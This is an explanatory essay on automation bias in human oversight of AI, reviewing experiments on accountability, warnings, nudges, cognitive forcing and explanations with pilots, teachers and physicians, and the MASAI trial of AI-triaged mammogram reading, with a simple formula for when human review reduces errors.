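If people relax because the machine seems to share the responsibility, holding them to account should make them more careful. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested this in *Accountability and automation bias* (2000). Students who expected to answer for their overall performance, or for the accuracy of their decisions, made fewer errors than students who did not expect to answer for anything. What people have to answer for probably matters a good deal, because a caseworker whose manager asks only about her daily quota has no comparable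 reason to open the payslip.

The results for pilots were less encouraging, and Mosier and colleagues found that imposing accountability on them made no significant difference. Pilots who said they felt accountable for their performance and for how they worked with the automation did check it more often and make fewer errors. But the researchers made this comparison after the fact, and conscientious pilots may be more likely both to feel accountable and to check. The comparison therefore doesn't show that an employer can make people feel accountable by announcing a rule.

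Skitka also tested the measures a manager would probably try first, using 144 students who worked either alone or in pairs. Some had training that told them to verify every instruction from the aid. For half of them, the word "Verify" appeared beside each instruction. Neither measure reduced errors. Adding a second crew member didn't either, even though the experimenters had told both members of each pair that they were responsible for monitoring. The second member also had arithmetic problems to solve, just as a real co-pilot has other duties. Students who learned about the two kinds of error and how people come to make them obeyed an average of 2.59 of six wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 after ordinary training, but they missed just as many unannounced events as everybody else.

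So an office that adds a second signature, or a box saying "I have verified this recommendation", may get very little for it.

More recent experiments with generative AI support the emphasis on accountability. *When humans stop thinking* (Le and Kunz, 2026) reports six experiments with 1,370 participants, 160 of them service employees. Participants who had little accountability for monitoring the AI's output were more likely to leave it unchecked and confirm false statements. Low accountability did more harm when the work was complex or the workload heavy, as is the case in many offices that buy AI.

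Accountability can also push people towards relying on the machine. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) cites a survey of Canadian judges and lawyers about software that predicts reoffending. Many did not think the software particularly reliable, but preferred to use it because it lowered the personal and professional risk of their decisions. If an organisation blames a reviewer for overriding good advice but excuses her for following bad advice, she is safest if she never overrides the machine. Unless she has to answer for both mistakes, accountability makes her a worse check on the machine than she was before.

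### One wrong mark with two labels

Comparing people who have an aid with people who have none cannot show whether they defer to machines in particular, although Skitka concluded that automation itself creates the bias. The students might have stopped watching the gauges just as readily if a human colleague had called out nearly all the events.

Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, separated the two possibilities. They showed 1,339 working teachers in Greece a pupil's exercise in the teacher's own subject. Each of its five parts was already labelled correct or incorrect, and under them was a mark of five out of ten, which was always wrong. In one version the pupil had four parts right and deserved eight, so five was too harsh. In the other the pupil had one part right and deserved two, so five was too lenient. The researchers told some teachers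 that a colleague had given the mark and others that an algorithmic grading system had. Each teacher then entered their own mark, and the researchers measured how far it was from the fair one, a distance they called the *grading fairness gap*. A teacher who left the mark at five had a gap of three points.

People tend to stay close to any number that somebody has just suggested to them, an effect known as *anchoring*. The teachers who saw a colleague's mark were as exposed to it as the others. Both groups had the same exercise, the same ticks and the same wrong mark, and chance decided which label each teacher saw. A systematic difference between the groups must therefore come from what the teachers believed about the source of the mark. Silicon Canals, a technology news site that went through the full paper, gives these average gaps:

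| Suggested mark of 5 | Fair mark | Gap when a colleague gave it | Gap when AI gave it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too harsh | 8 | 1.384 | 1.584 |
| Too lenient | 2 | 1.930 | 1.813 |

The gap was 22% larger under the AI label when the mark was harsh, but the label made no detectable difference when the mark was lenient. The 22% comes from an estimate of 0.300 points, adjusted for the teachers' characteristics. The unadjusted difference between the two averages is 0.2 points, or about 14%.

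Both figures are small compared with the 1.4 points by which teachers missed the correct mark when they believed they were correcting a colleague rather than an AI. They could have worked out that mark by counting ticks. A school worried about wrong marks reaching pupils should probably consider first whether to give teachers a suggested mark at all, and only then whether a person or an AI should suggest it.

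To explain why teachers deferred to the AI only when it was harsh, Goulas and colleagues suggest that severity itself made the algorithm look competent. After entering their marks, teachers rated the source on ability, comprehension, fairness, intent and responsibility. They generally rated the algorithm below the colleague, but the gap in ability was smaller when the algorithm's mark was severe. The researchers estimate that perceived ability and responsibility explain over half of the effect, though they call this evidence suggestive. Silicon Canals cautions that a teacher who has just let a mark stand has a motive to think well of whoever gave it.

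The teachers were, on average, somewhat unwilling to let AI grade, scoring −1.03 on a scale from −5 to +5. Megalokonomou told Dolan (2026), in *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes*, that this distrust had not made them more vigilant. The effect was statistically significant among teachers who were under 51, had postgraduate degrees or rated their own technological literacy highly, but not among older, less educated or less confident teachers. The confidence intervals for some of these comparisons overlap, so the groups may not really differ, and Monash University's *Study finds people more likely to trust AI than humans* goes too far in concluding that the first group was the least likely to challenge a harsh AI grade.

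The survey took a typical teacher about seven minutes, and no pupil's grade depended on it. Real marking is more ambiguous and more tiring, which could make teachers rely more on the AI. But a teacher who has to explain the grade to a parent may check it more carefully.

### What a warning can do

The European Union's AI Act relies partly on human overseers being aware that AI makes mistakes. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, Vicente and Matute (2026) ran three experiments to test how much this awareness helps. Participants played doctors diagnosing an invented disease from pictures of tissue. Each picture contained dark and light cells, and the diagnosis depended on which colour was more common. Participants first had to show in practice rounds that they could make the diagnosis. An AI then recommended a diagnosis for each of 60 pictures. It was wrong only on the ten pictures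 that had 40% dark cells and 60% light cells.

In the first experiment, with 175 students, one group was told in advance that 20% of the recommendations were wrong, another that 80% were correct, and a third was told nothing about accuracy. The third group followed the wrong recommendations more and more as the task went on. In the second half of the pictures that the AI got wrong, it made significantly more errors than the group told about the 20%. Vicente and Matute conclude that emphasising the risk of error helps more than emphasising accuracy. Their results support only the weaker claim that warning people about errors helps more than telling them nothing, because the two informed groups did not differ significantly from each other.

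At the end, participants estimated how often the AI had been wrong. The true figure was about 17%. The uninformed group's estimate was the closest, at 22%, which suggests they followed the AI even though they had noticed roughly how unreliable it was.

Participants then classified more pictures without the AI. In an earlier experiment, Vicente and Matute had found that people keep making a biased AI's errors after they stop using it, which would make a long-serving reviewer a poor check on the system she reviews. A general warning about errors and bias reduced this effect in the second experiment, which had 198 participants. In the third experiment, warned participants who used the AI still made more errors than an added group who got the warning but never used the AI.

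The warning reduces the damage from bad advice but does not eliminate it. This result would not hold for every job. People could do this task well alone, so the AI could help them only a little. Where a system is often right when its user would be wrong, warned users could easily outperform people working alone, as the aided students did in the flight task.

### Misplaced trust or a mental shortcut

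Jovchevski and colleagues find two explanations of automation bias in the research. On the *cognitive-heuristic account*, people use the machine's cue instead of looking for themselves, to save mental effort. On the *overtrust account*, they trust the machine too much. Somebody who takes the shortcut has not looked at the contrary evidence (*weak automation bias*, in the paper's terms), while somebody who trusts too much may have looked at it and set it aside (*strong automation bias*).

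People may follow an AI's advice even against a judgment they have already formed. The best evidence is a 2024 experiment by Klingbeil and colleagues in which players decided whether to cooperate with a stranger after seeing the stranger's past choices. Among players who had judged the stranger very unlikely to cooperate, 6% of a control group cooperated, compared with 44% of those encouraged to do so by advice labelled as coming from an AI. The same advice from a human expert had no significant effect. Because these players had already formed a judgment, a failure to look at the evidence cannot explain why they followed the AI. Pathologists have also abandoned correct estimates for an AI's wrong ones.

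Jovchevski and colleagues argue that reviewers can be biased when they defer to an AI, even if they are unsure of their own judgment, although a sceptic might call this deference rational. In their example, a loan officer thinks an applicant with irregular income is probably creditworthy, but is not confident. The AI rates the applicant as high risk. The officer knows that the AI's training data contained too few people with this kind of income, yet he defers because it has usually been right. He is biased because he had a specific reason to distrust the AI in this case.

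This works for the loan officer because of what he knew, but it helps less when a reviewer has no such knowledge. If she is right 70% of the time and the system is right 95% of the time, she should usually defer to the system when they disagree. She will sometimes give up a correct answer that way, so one bad outcome cannot show that she trusted the system too much.

The experiments support different explanations. The flight students underestimated the aid's reliability but still obeyed most of its wrong instructions, so an inflated opinion of it is unlikely to be the reason. The uninformed students in the tissue experiment are a similar case. Both groups' behaviour is better explained as a shortcut to save effort. But accepting a suggested mark saves as much effort when it comes from a colleague as when it comes from an AI, so a shortcut cannot explain why the label changed the teachers'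 response to a harsh mark.

Skitka and her colleagues suggested a way to reconcile these results. As Jovchevski and colleagues recount it, believing that computers are superior strongly predicted compliance when all the relevant information was easy to see. When people had to work to find the information, attention and effort mattered far more, and in the 2000 study the link between such beliefs and obeying wrong instructions was fairly weak. The teachers had only five ticks and crosses to look at, while the flight students had to attend to a joystick, a map and four gauges at once. If this is right, correcting a reviewer's opinion of the system will help when the evidence is easy to see, but she will need time to find evidence that is scattered.

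The two kinds of bias also involve different moral failures. Jovchevski and colleagues regard the weak kind as negligence when the stakes are high, because the reviewer ought to have checked. This applies only if she could have used the contrary evidence in practice. If an unreasonable workload prevented that, they would not call her error automation bias at all. By this standard, the fault lies mostly with the office that set the caseload rather than with the caseworker who had 72 seconds.

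They think the strong kind involves *epistemic deference*, which means treating a judgment as more credible than one's own simply because of its source. They accept this where a system is reliably and significantly better than people at something people cannot verify. Otherwise, they object that the reviewer acts less autonomously and that she fails in a duty to exercise human judgment when a decision could seriously harm somebody. She is less autonomous because she may be acting against what she can readily see for herself, and may gradually stop regarding herself as entitled to decide. They propose design tools that slow the reviewer down and make her reflect before she accepts a recommendation.

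The objection based on the duty of judgment seems the more serious of the two, at least to a tenant who was promised a human decision and got the software's decision, signed by a person. But the tenant most wants a correct decision, and human judgment does not always make one more likely.

### When review removes more errors than it adds

Suppose the benefits software makes 1,000 recommendations and 5% of them are wrong. A reviewer catches half of the errors but also wrongly overturns 2% of the correct recommendations. She removes 25 of the 50 errors and adds 19 new ones (2% of 950), so her review reduces the number of wrong decisions from 50 to 44.

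The supplier then improves the software until only 1% of its recommendations are wrong. The same reviewer now corrects five of the ten errors but adds about 20 by wrongly changing 2% of the 990 correct recommendations. The office sends out about 25 wrong decisions, where the software alone would have produced ten. Her judgment is as good as before, but she has fewer errors to catch and slightly more correct recommendations to wrongly change.

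Let *e* be the share of outputs that are wrong, *c* the share of those errors that the reviewer catches and corrects, and *f* the share of correct outputs that she wrongly overturns. After review, the share of wrong decisions is

e(1 − c) + (1 − e)f

Review reduces the number of errors only if it removes more than it adds:

e × c > (1 − e) × f, or equivalently e > f / (c + f)

This reviewer's threshold is 0.02 / 0.52, or about 3.8%. She helps if the software is wrong more often than that, and otherwise does harm. Bainbridge observed that people find it hard to keep watching for something that rarely happens, so as software improves, *c* will probably fall, which would raise the threshold.

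The flight experiment fits the same arithmetic. The aid handled 88 of the 100 events correctly. From Skitka's averages, the students correctly handled 5.64 of the 12 events that the aid got wrong and failed on 4.97 of the 88 that it got right. Together they scored 88.67, less than one event more than the aid would have scored acting alone. At these rates, the students improve on the aid only when it is wrong more than 10.7% of the time, and it was wrong 12% of the time.

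Counting errors treats them all as equally bad, which they rarely are. Suppose all 1,000 recommendations are refusals, and the office considers a wrongful refusal ten times as bad as paying someone who is not entitled. If the software is wrong 1% of the time, the five refusals the reviewer corrects count for 50 and the 20 mistaken payments she adds count for 20, so she is worth employing even though she adds more errors than she corrects. The formula also leaves out a reviewer's other work for tenants, such as explaining decisions.

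The office could also give her fewer cases. Suppose it can pick out 50 of the 1,000 recommendations, perhaps those with irregular payments, and that these contain five of the ten errors. If she reviews only these, she catches two or three errors and wrongly overturns about one correct recommendation. The total number of errors then falls from ten to between eight and nine. She would also have twenty times as long for each claim, which ought to improve both *c* and *f*.

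None of this helps an office that does not know how often its reviewer catches the software's errors and how often she overrides correct recommendations. With the improved software she overrides about 25 recommendations in 1,000 and is wrong in about 20 of those cases, but a log of her overrides records only that she disagreed. The office can measure both rates by slipping old claims with known answers into her ordinary work, including some the software got wrong and some it got right.

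## Doctors given wrong AI advice: what training and interface changes achieve

Medical researchers have planted errors in an AI's advice to measure how often doctors catch them. Doctors should be harder to mislead than the students in the flight experiment, because they know their subject and are used to answering for their decisions.

### Trained doctors and planted errors

Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues tested 44 doctors in Pakistan between June and August 2025. According to *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, all of them had completed 20 hours of training in large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT. The course covered what the models can do, how to write instructions for them and how to evaluate their output critically. Each doctor then had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, using ordinary reference material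 and, if they wished, recommendations from the model GPT-4o. Half the doctors, chosen at random, could see the model's original recommendations. The other half could see a version in which the researchers had deliberately put errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases. The trial's registration, Lahore University of Management Sciences' *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, describes these errors as subtle but clinically significant, and as identifiable by a trained doctor.

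Reviewers marked the answers without knowing which advice each doctor had received. Under the scoring rules in the university's *Trust or Verify?* (2025), doctors earned points for plausible diagnoses, the findings for and against them, their final choice and sensible next steps. Doctors given sound advice averaged 84.9%, and those given flawed advice averaged 73.3%.

These averages differ by 11.6 points, but Qazi and colleagues report an adjusted difference of 14.0 points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). An adjusted difference estimates what the gap would have been if the two groups had been alike in the characteristics included in the statistical model. Random allocation makes groups alike on average, but with only 22 doctors in each, one group can easily end up with more of the stronger ones. Because the adjustment widened the gap, the doctors given flawed advice probably had a small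 advantage, worth about 2.4 points, that hid part of the flawed advice's effect.

Both figures are averages over six cases, only three of which contained planted errors. If the errors had no effect on the other three, the gap on the flawed cases was about 28 points. Some doctors never looked at the advice. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of each group consulted ChatGPT.

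The trial could not show whether the training helped, because every doctor had taken the course. These doctors lost 14 points on average. If untrained doctors would have lost 28, the training prevented half the damage, but if they would also have lost 14, it prevented none. *Co-Defining Transparency for Clinical AI* (2026) accurately notes that AI-literacy training did not eliminate automation bias. To find out whether training reduces it, researchers would have to give the course to a random half of the doctors, then plant errors in the AI advice for some of the trained and some of the untrained.

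An earlier trial had a more encouraging result but also had no untrained doctors for comparison. In *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, 58 AI-trained doctors in Pakistan completed the trial. Those who could consult a language model scored 71.4% per case, compared with 42.6% for those with only conventional resources, an adjusted difference of 27.5 points. The paper concludes that there is a critical need for AI education, but without an untrained group, the benefit may have come entirely from access to the model.

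### Wrong information from any source

A sceptic could object that, in the trial with planted errors, the doctors' scores might have fallen just as far if the same wrong information had come from another source, such as a colleague or a textbook.

The objection is right that the trial does not show whether the doctors would have resisted the same errors from a person, because they all knew that the advice came from ChatGPT. Testing this would require presenting the same error sometimes as AI advice and sometimes as a person's, as in the experiment with Greek teachers.

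The gap might have arisen even if the doctors didn't believe the wrong advice. A doctor who spotted all three errors would still have had to solve those cases without help, while doctors in the other group had correct recommendations to read. In the earlier trial, access to a language model raised scores by 27.5 points per case. Losing that help on three of six cases would lower a doctor's average by nearly 14 points, almost exactly the reported gap. The two trials had different participants, so the match may be a coincidence, but ruling out this explanation would have required a group with no AI advice.

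A randomised study published in 2023 by Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan did include a comparison with unaided doctors. Clinicians diagnosed patients with the help of AI models that read medical images. Systematically biased models made the clinicians less accurate than they were without AI, by more than 11 percentage points, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*.

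The choice of remedy depends on whether a colleague's wrong advice would have misled the doctors just as much. If doctors trust AI in particular too much, telling them how often it is wrong should help. If any plausible suggestion misleads them, they need an independent way to check it. The distinction makes little difference to the patient. AI errors would be no less worrying if colleagues misled doctors just as much, because a language model can give the same wrong answer in every hospital that uses it, whereas a mistaken colleague misleads only the doctors who ask him.

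### A traffic light beside the advice

The Lahore researchers next tried to help doctors tell sound recommendations from flawed ones. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, posted in June 2026, Qazi, Ali and colleagues gave 72 doctors with AI training six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained deliberate errors, and this time every doctor was given them. A random half of the doctors also got a *behavioural nudge*, a change to the display that steers attention without removing any choice.

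At the top of the panel, the nudge showed doctors how accurate ChatGPT had been on standard medical tests. Beside each recommendation, it showed a percentage and a coloured light. To produce these, the researchers averaged three language models' confidence ratings for the recommendation, according to the design that Lahore University of Management Sciences registered. The light was red if the average was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it was above that but below 100%, and green at 100%.

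Doctors with the nudge scored 7.6 points higher than those who saw the recommendations alone, with a confidence interval from 1.4 to 13.9, so the true benefit could be trivial or large. The score combines cases with sound and flawed advice, so the nudge may have helped doctors reject bad advice, accept good advice, or both. The comparison also can't separate the effect of the general accuracy figure from that of the light.

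The light probably did more than direct doctors' attention, because it also gave them a second opinion from three models. A doctor who follows a red light may just be relying on those three models instead of the first. This could still work well if the three models recognise the errors, but planted errors may be unusually easy to recognise. GPT-5.1, one of the three judges, is likely to flag a recommendation that researchers have altered, but it may rate a mistake of its own as reliable. A hospital considering such a light should first find out how often it turns green beside errors that nobody planted.

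### Deciding before seeing the advice

*Show me the evidence* (2026) sorts remedies for over-reliance into two broad groups. Some, like the traffic light, help people judge how reliable the AI is. Others make people consider the evidence for themselves. The best known of these is *cognitive forcing*, in which the interface makes it harder to accept a recommendation without thinking, typically by requiring users to commit to a view before they see the AI's. In the benefits office, the caseworker would have to choose between paying, refusing and investigating before the software's recommendation appeared.

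*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca and colleagues, 2021) gave the idea influential early support, reporting that cognitive forcing can reduce over-reliance on AI. The method also helps anyone tracing responsibility, because it records what the person thought before the AI influenced her.

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) shows how much can still go wrong when people commit to an answer before seeing the AI's. In the study, 46 skin specialists answered 16 multiple-choice questions each. They first answered alone, then saw the answer of CORA, a language model that searches medical texts and cites the passages it used. They judged whether each passage supported CORA's answer, then kept or changed their own.

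Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Across 736 decisions, they corrected 110 wrong answers and replaced 23 correct ones with wrong ones. To separate good reliance from bad, Chanda and colleagues used two measures:

- *Relative AI reliance* is the share of cases in which the physician switched to CORA's answer, out of all those in which the physician was wrong at first and CORA was right. It was 110 out of 171, or 64.3%.
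- *Relative self-reliance* is the share of cases in which the physician kept their own answer, out of all those in which the physician was right at first and CORA was wrong. It was 31 out of 48, or 64.6%.

Perfectly appropriate reliance would score 100% on both measures. They exclude cases where the physician and the AI agreed at the start, because those cases don't show whether the physician would have deferred to the AI if they had disagreed.

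Although the two percentages are almost equal, physicians failed to take CORA's correct answer 61 times and gave up a correct answer for CORA's wrong one only 17 times. Committing to an answer first may have contributed to the 61 failures, if physicians felt a need to defend what they had written down. No group saw CORA's answer straight away, so the study cannot show whether committing first helped or hurt.

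On these figures, CORA alone would have been wrong in 92 of the 736 decisions, or 12.5%, while the physicians who had its help were wrong in 128. They corrected 31 of CORA's errors but were wrong in 67 cases where it was right. By the formula for when review removes more errors than it adds, physicians with these rates would improve on CORA only if it were wrong more than about 24% of the time.

This does not justify removing the physicians, because the researchers used only questions for which CORA had judged its search results sufficient, and a clinic cannot choose its patients that way. Some errors are also far more dangerous than others. But it does mean that physicians' accuracy can rise, as it did here from 70.8% to 82.6%, even if they review the system poorly. Stronger models make the problem harder. GPT-5 scored 93.0% with the same search system on a larger set of questions.

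### Citations and explanations

Explanations are supposed to solve this problem by letting a reviewer see whether the advice is well founded. In the tracing theory, they would help the reviewer understand a decision rather than merely sign it.

Physicians were more likely to follow CORA's answer when they thought the passages it cited supported it. This helped when CORA was right and they had been wrong. They switched to the correct answer in 76.9% of cases where they thought at least one passage supported it, compared with 34.0% where none seemed to. But it hurt when CORA was wrong and they had been right. They kept their correct answer in 23 of 25 cases where no passage seemed to support CORA's answer, but in only 8 of 23 where at least one did.

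A supportive citation was a sensible reason to take CORA's answer more seriously, because CORA was right on 92.9% of the questions where at least one citation seemed supportive and on 65.8% of the rest. The problem was passages that covered the right disease or drug but did not establish the answer. Such a passage gives a reviewer the impression of having verified something, so an answer that cites one may be more dangerous than an answer with no source.

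These numbers are small, and the researchers did not assign good and bad citations at random. Physicians also rated the passages after seeing CORA's answer, so those inclined to accept the answer may have rated them generously. Chanda and colleagues suggest testing interfaces that flag a weak search, or that distinguish sources that prove the answer from those that only match its subject.

In Jabbour's study, explanations did little to repair the harm from biased models. AuntMinnieEurope reports that biased predictions lowered accuracy by more than 11 points without explanations and by about nine points with them. Ordinary models with explanations raised it by over four points. But the form of an explanation may matter a good deal. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* found large differences between formats in a radiology experiment. Compared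 with physicians without AI, accuracy was 5.0 points higher with the model's standard output and 2.5 points higher with a list of possible diagnoses, though both gains were small enough to be due to chance.

Part of the difficulty is that, as *Augmentation or erosion?* observes, an older instrument such as a laboratory analyser supplies data for the clinician to interpret, whereas an AI system supplies an interpretation. An explanation from the same system is a second interpretation, and checking it may take as much work as making the diagnosis.

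### Advice that makes the user do more of the thinking

An interface can also withhold a definite recommendation, so that the doctor has to choose. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 228 critical-care physicians in the United States. They had to decide how much fluid and how much blood-pressure-raising medication to give patients with sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The researchers' AI system had produced better-rated decisions across the records of 6,928 patients than the doctors who had treated them, but it performed worse in several kinds of complex case. The experiment used six complex cases, where doctors would most want help and the advice was often poor.

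Each physician received one of three kinds of advice and decided one case without any. A panel of five sepsis experts had rated the possible treatments beforehand.

| What the physician saw | Optimal choices | Optimal choices if always following the advice |
|---|---|---|
| No AI advice | 47.1% | – |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Two or three options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
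| One to three options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

Physicians who saw one recommendation did significantly better than those who saw options to avoid, although the researchers had expected the less prescriptive formats to protect physicians from bad advice. No format differed significantly from no advice, so the experiment does not show that any of them improved care.

Physicians seem to have used the single recommendation as something to argue with. When it was poor, they often chose a treatment close to it but better. Several said it had made them think harder about the patient, and one said, "I felt like someone else was watching over me judging my decision." Physicians who saw several options complained of contradictory suggestions, and many who saw options to avoid wanted to know what to do instead. When a format demands more thought, people may give that extra thought to the interface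 rather than the patient.

Physicians still sometimes deferred to the advice. Those who saw a single recommendation chose that exact treatment 18.8 percentage points more often than unaided physicians did, and this increase was not significantly smaller when the advice was poor.

Sivaraman and colleagues also show a weakness in the usual measures of appropriate reliance. A physician who turns a poor AI plan into a good one has neither accepted the advice nor ignored it, but her decision would appear as a rejection in a log that records only agreement. Their results also give reason for caution about the accuracy figure in the Lahore nudge, because a system's average accuracy can be much higher than its accuracy on difficult cases.

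A more promising kind of friction lets the clinician decide first and then has the AI check for problems. In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), a tool called AI Consult checked clinicians' decisions during real visits and showed a red alert when it found a serious concern. Over time, clinicians with the tool made fewer of the common mistakes that triggered red alerts. They seem to have learned from earlier alerts, the opposite of the loss of skill that Bainbridge feared. This design also leaves the decision with the person who answers for it and takes up her time only when the tool flags a specific problem.

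But the clinicians who left the most red alerts unresolved got worse again towards the end of the period, and the researchers suspect that they had generally stopped engaging with the tool. Alerts also cannot correct mistakes that the AI fails to recognise, and clinicians who come to expect alerts may take the absence of one as approval, which would be an error of omission.

### Learning from patients that the AI is wrong

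Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, tested whether doctors discover that an AI system is bad by seeing what happens to their patients. In the first experiment, 105 physicians treated 60 fictitious patients for an invented syndrome. An AI had labelled half of the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as barely sensitive. For each patient, the physician decided whether to give the drug and then learned at once whether the patient had recovered.

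The labels were worthless, since 70% of patients in both groups recovered with the drug and 20% without it. Yet the physicians gave the drug more often to patients labelled as highly sensitive, and generally continued to trust the classification. Neither their opinion of its reliability nor their general attitude to AI detectably affected how often they gave the drug. In a second experiment the drug had no effect, and the physicians failed to notice that too.

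Following the labels can produce evidence that appears to confirm them. Suppose a physician gives the drug to 24 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients and to 15 of the 30 others. At the experiment's recovery rates, she should see about 18 recoveries in the first group and 13 or 14 in the second. The difference comes entirely from her treating more of the first group, but it makes the AI look right. To find the mistake, she would have to compare only the treated patients, who recover at a rate of 70% in both groups.

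Believing the label at first was reasonable, since the physicians knew nothing else about the patients. In ordinary practice, doctors would have symptoms, histories and test results to check it against. But they would also usually wait much longer to learn the outcome, and would rarely see 60 similar patients in a row, so it would be unwise to rely on experience alone to teach them to judge the system they use. The hospital has records of many more patients, and could compare the recovery rates of treated and untreated patients for them, after allowing for differences in how ill the two groups were.

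## AI in cancer screening: dividing the work, keeping skill and assigning liability

In the trials that tested the effect of wrong AI advice, a doctor examined every case and the AI added an opinion. A hospital can also use AI to decide how much attention doctors give each case. Breast cancer screening is well suited to this because almost all the women who attend are healthy, yet European guidelines recommend that two radiologists read every mammogram (a breast X-ray). The second reading finds a few more cancers but takes up the time of radiologists, who are scarce in many countries.

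The Swedish trial Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) randomly assigned 105,934 women to either this double reading or an arrangement in which AI divided up the work. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial's main result.

### How MASAI divided the work

Lång, Josefsson and colleagues describe the procedure in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, an earlier safety analysis of the first 80,033 women. In the AI group, software gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the mammograms that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The radiologists could see the score. For scores of 8 and above, the software also marked suspicious areas, but radiologists first looked at the images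 without the marks. A radiologist always decided whether to recall the woman for more tests. Only radiologists with more than two years' experience could read alone, which kept their authority in line with their ability.

| AI risk score | Women | Radiologists per mammogram | Cancers found | Women screened per cancer found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 30,464 | One | 6 | About 5,000 |
| 8–9 | 6,351 | One | 30 | 212 |
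| 10 | 2,875 | Two | 208 | 14 |

The women who scored 10 made up about 7% of the group but had 85% of the cancers that screening found, so the second radiologist's time went to those most likely to have cancer. Radiologists did 46,345 readings in the AI group, 44.3% fewer than the 83,231 in the other group.

*Augmentation or erosion?* reports that screening in the full trial detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without it. Specificity, the share of women without cancer who got the all-clear, was 98.5% in both groups, so the increase did not come from recalling more healthy women.

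The trial's main measure was *interval cancers*, which doctors diagnose between screening rounds or within two years of the last one. Interval cancers tend to have a worse prognosis, and some are cancers that a radiologist should have seen. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the other group, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The researchers had decided beforehand to accept the AI arrangement if they could rule out an increase of more than 20%, and they narrowly did. ecancer, a cancer news site, reported that AI reduces interval cancers by 12%, but the confidence interval also includes an increase of 18%.

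*Sensitivity*, the share of all these cancers that screening caught, was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without. Most of this improvement comes from the extra cancers found at screening, 1.4 per 1,000 women, since interval cancers fell by only 0.2 per 1,000. Some of the extra cancers would presumably have been found at a later screening. Others might never have made the woman ill, so finding them would lead to unnecessary treatment. The safety analysis gave some reason to worry about this, because radiologists using AI found 60 cancers that had not yet invaded the surrounding tissue, compared with 38 without AI. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* is more optimistic, because most of the additional cancers in the full trial were small and invasive. MASAI therefore gives good evidence that a hospital can safely divide the work this way, but weaker evidence about how many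 women benefited from the extra detection.

### Sending a case to someone and telling them the answer

MASAI changed who read each mammogram and what they knew when they read it. Sending a mammogram to a second radiologist adds another person's judgment, whereas showing a radiologist the software's score alters her own. If the software gives a cancer a low score, a radiologist who has seen that score may be more likely to miss the cancer.

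Lång and colleagues wanted the score to influence radiologists, expecting that a low score would make them less inclined to recall healthy women and a high score would make them less inclined to dismiss a cancer. This is reasonable, since a faint shadow is more likely to be cancer in a group where one woman in 14 has the disease than in a group where one in 5,000 does.

They concluded that the score had not caused harmful automation bias, because the false positive rate was 1.5% in both groups, but this is weak evidence. Having one reader instead of two tends to lower false positives, which could have hidden an increase caused by the score. False positives also don't include errors of omission, such as missing a cancer because its score is low. Interval cancers do include those errors, and their overall rate is reassuring, though fewer misses at high scores could have offset more misses at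 low ones.

The radiologists' decisions about the women with the highest scores are better evidence that they were still using their own judgement. They were instructed to recall the roughly 1% of women with the highest risk, except for obvious false positives. They did not recall 301 of these 490 women. Of the 189 they recalled, 136 had cancer.

Hospitals can also withhold the AI's result from radiologists while they read the mammograms. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes another study, ScreenTrustCAD, that did this with two radiologists reading each mammogram. If the AI's score passed a set level, the case went to a joint discussion even when neither radiologist had flagged it. This keeps the opinions independent and leaves a record of each, but it saves less time than MASAI's arrangement because two radiologists still read every mammogram.

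Dividing the work also requires somebody to decide, and answer for, the score at which a mammogram gets a second reader. Suppose a cancer scores 9 and the only radiologist who reads it misses it. A second radiologist might have caught it, but whoever set the cutoff at 10 decided there would be only one reader, and only that reader's name is on the report. This will happen fairly often, because in earlier studies of the same software only 45% of interval cancers had scored 10, so more than half were in the range where MASAI provided one reader. A hospital that adopts the arrangement should name the person who sets the cutoff and checks its results.

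### When to automate, assist or leave a case to people

About two thirds of the readings in the AI group were of mammograms that scored 1 to 7, and those readings found six cancers. A hospital might reasonably ask whether the software could clear those women without a radiologist.

Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, offer a general method for such choices, which they revised in August 2026. It covers tasks where each case needs one of two answers, such as true or false. The AI gives a probability *x* that the answer is "true", and the probabilities are *calibrated*, so that 80% of the statements rated at 80% really are true. An organisation that automatically picks the likelier answer will be right with probability max(*x*, 1 − *x*). If it shows *x* to a person and lets her decide, she will be right with some probability V(*x*), which the organisation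 can measure. To get the most answers right, it should automate whenever

max(x, 1 − x) > V(x)

Suppose the AI puts the chance that a statement is true at 3%. Automatically marking it false is right 97% of the time. If people who see the 3% figure are right only 90% of the time, involving them makes the decisions less accurate. At 50%, the automatic answer is right only half the time, so people who are right 70% of the time should decide. (The 90% and 70% are invented.) V(*x*), people's accuracy when they see the AI's figure *x*, already includes the effects of their biases, effort and private knowledge, so the designer does not need a theory of any of them.

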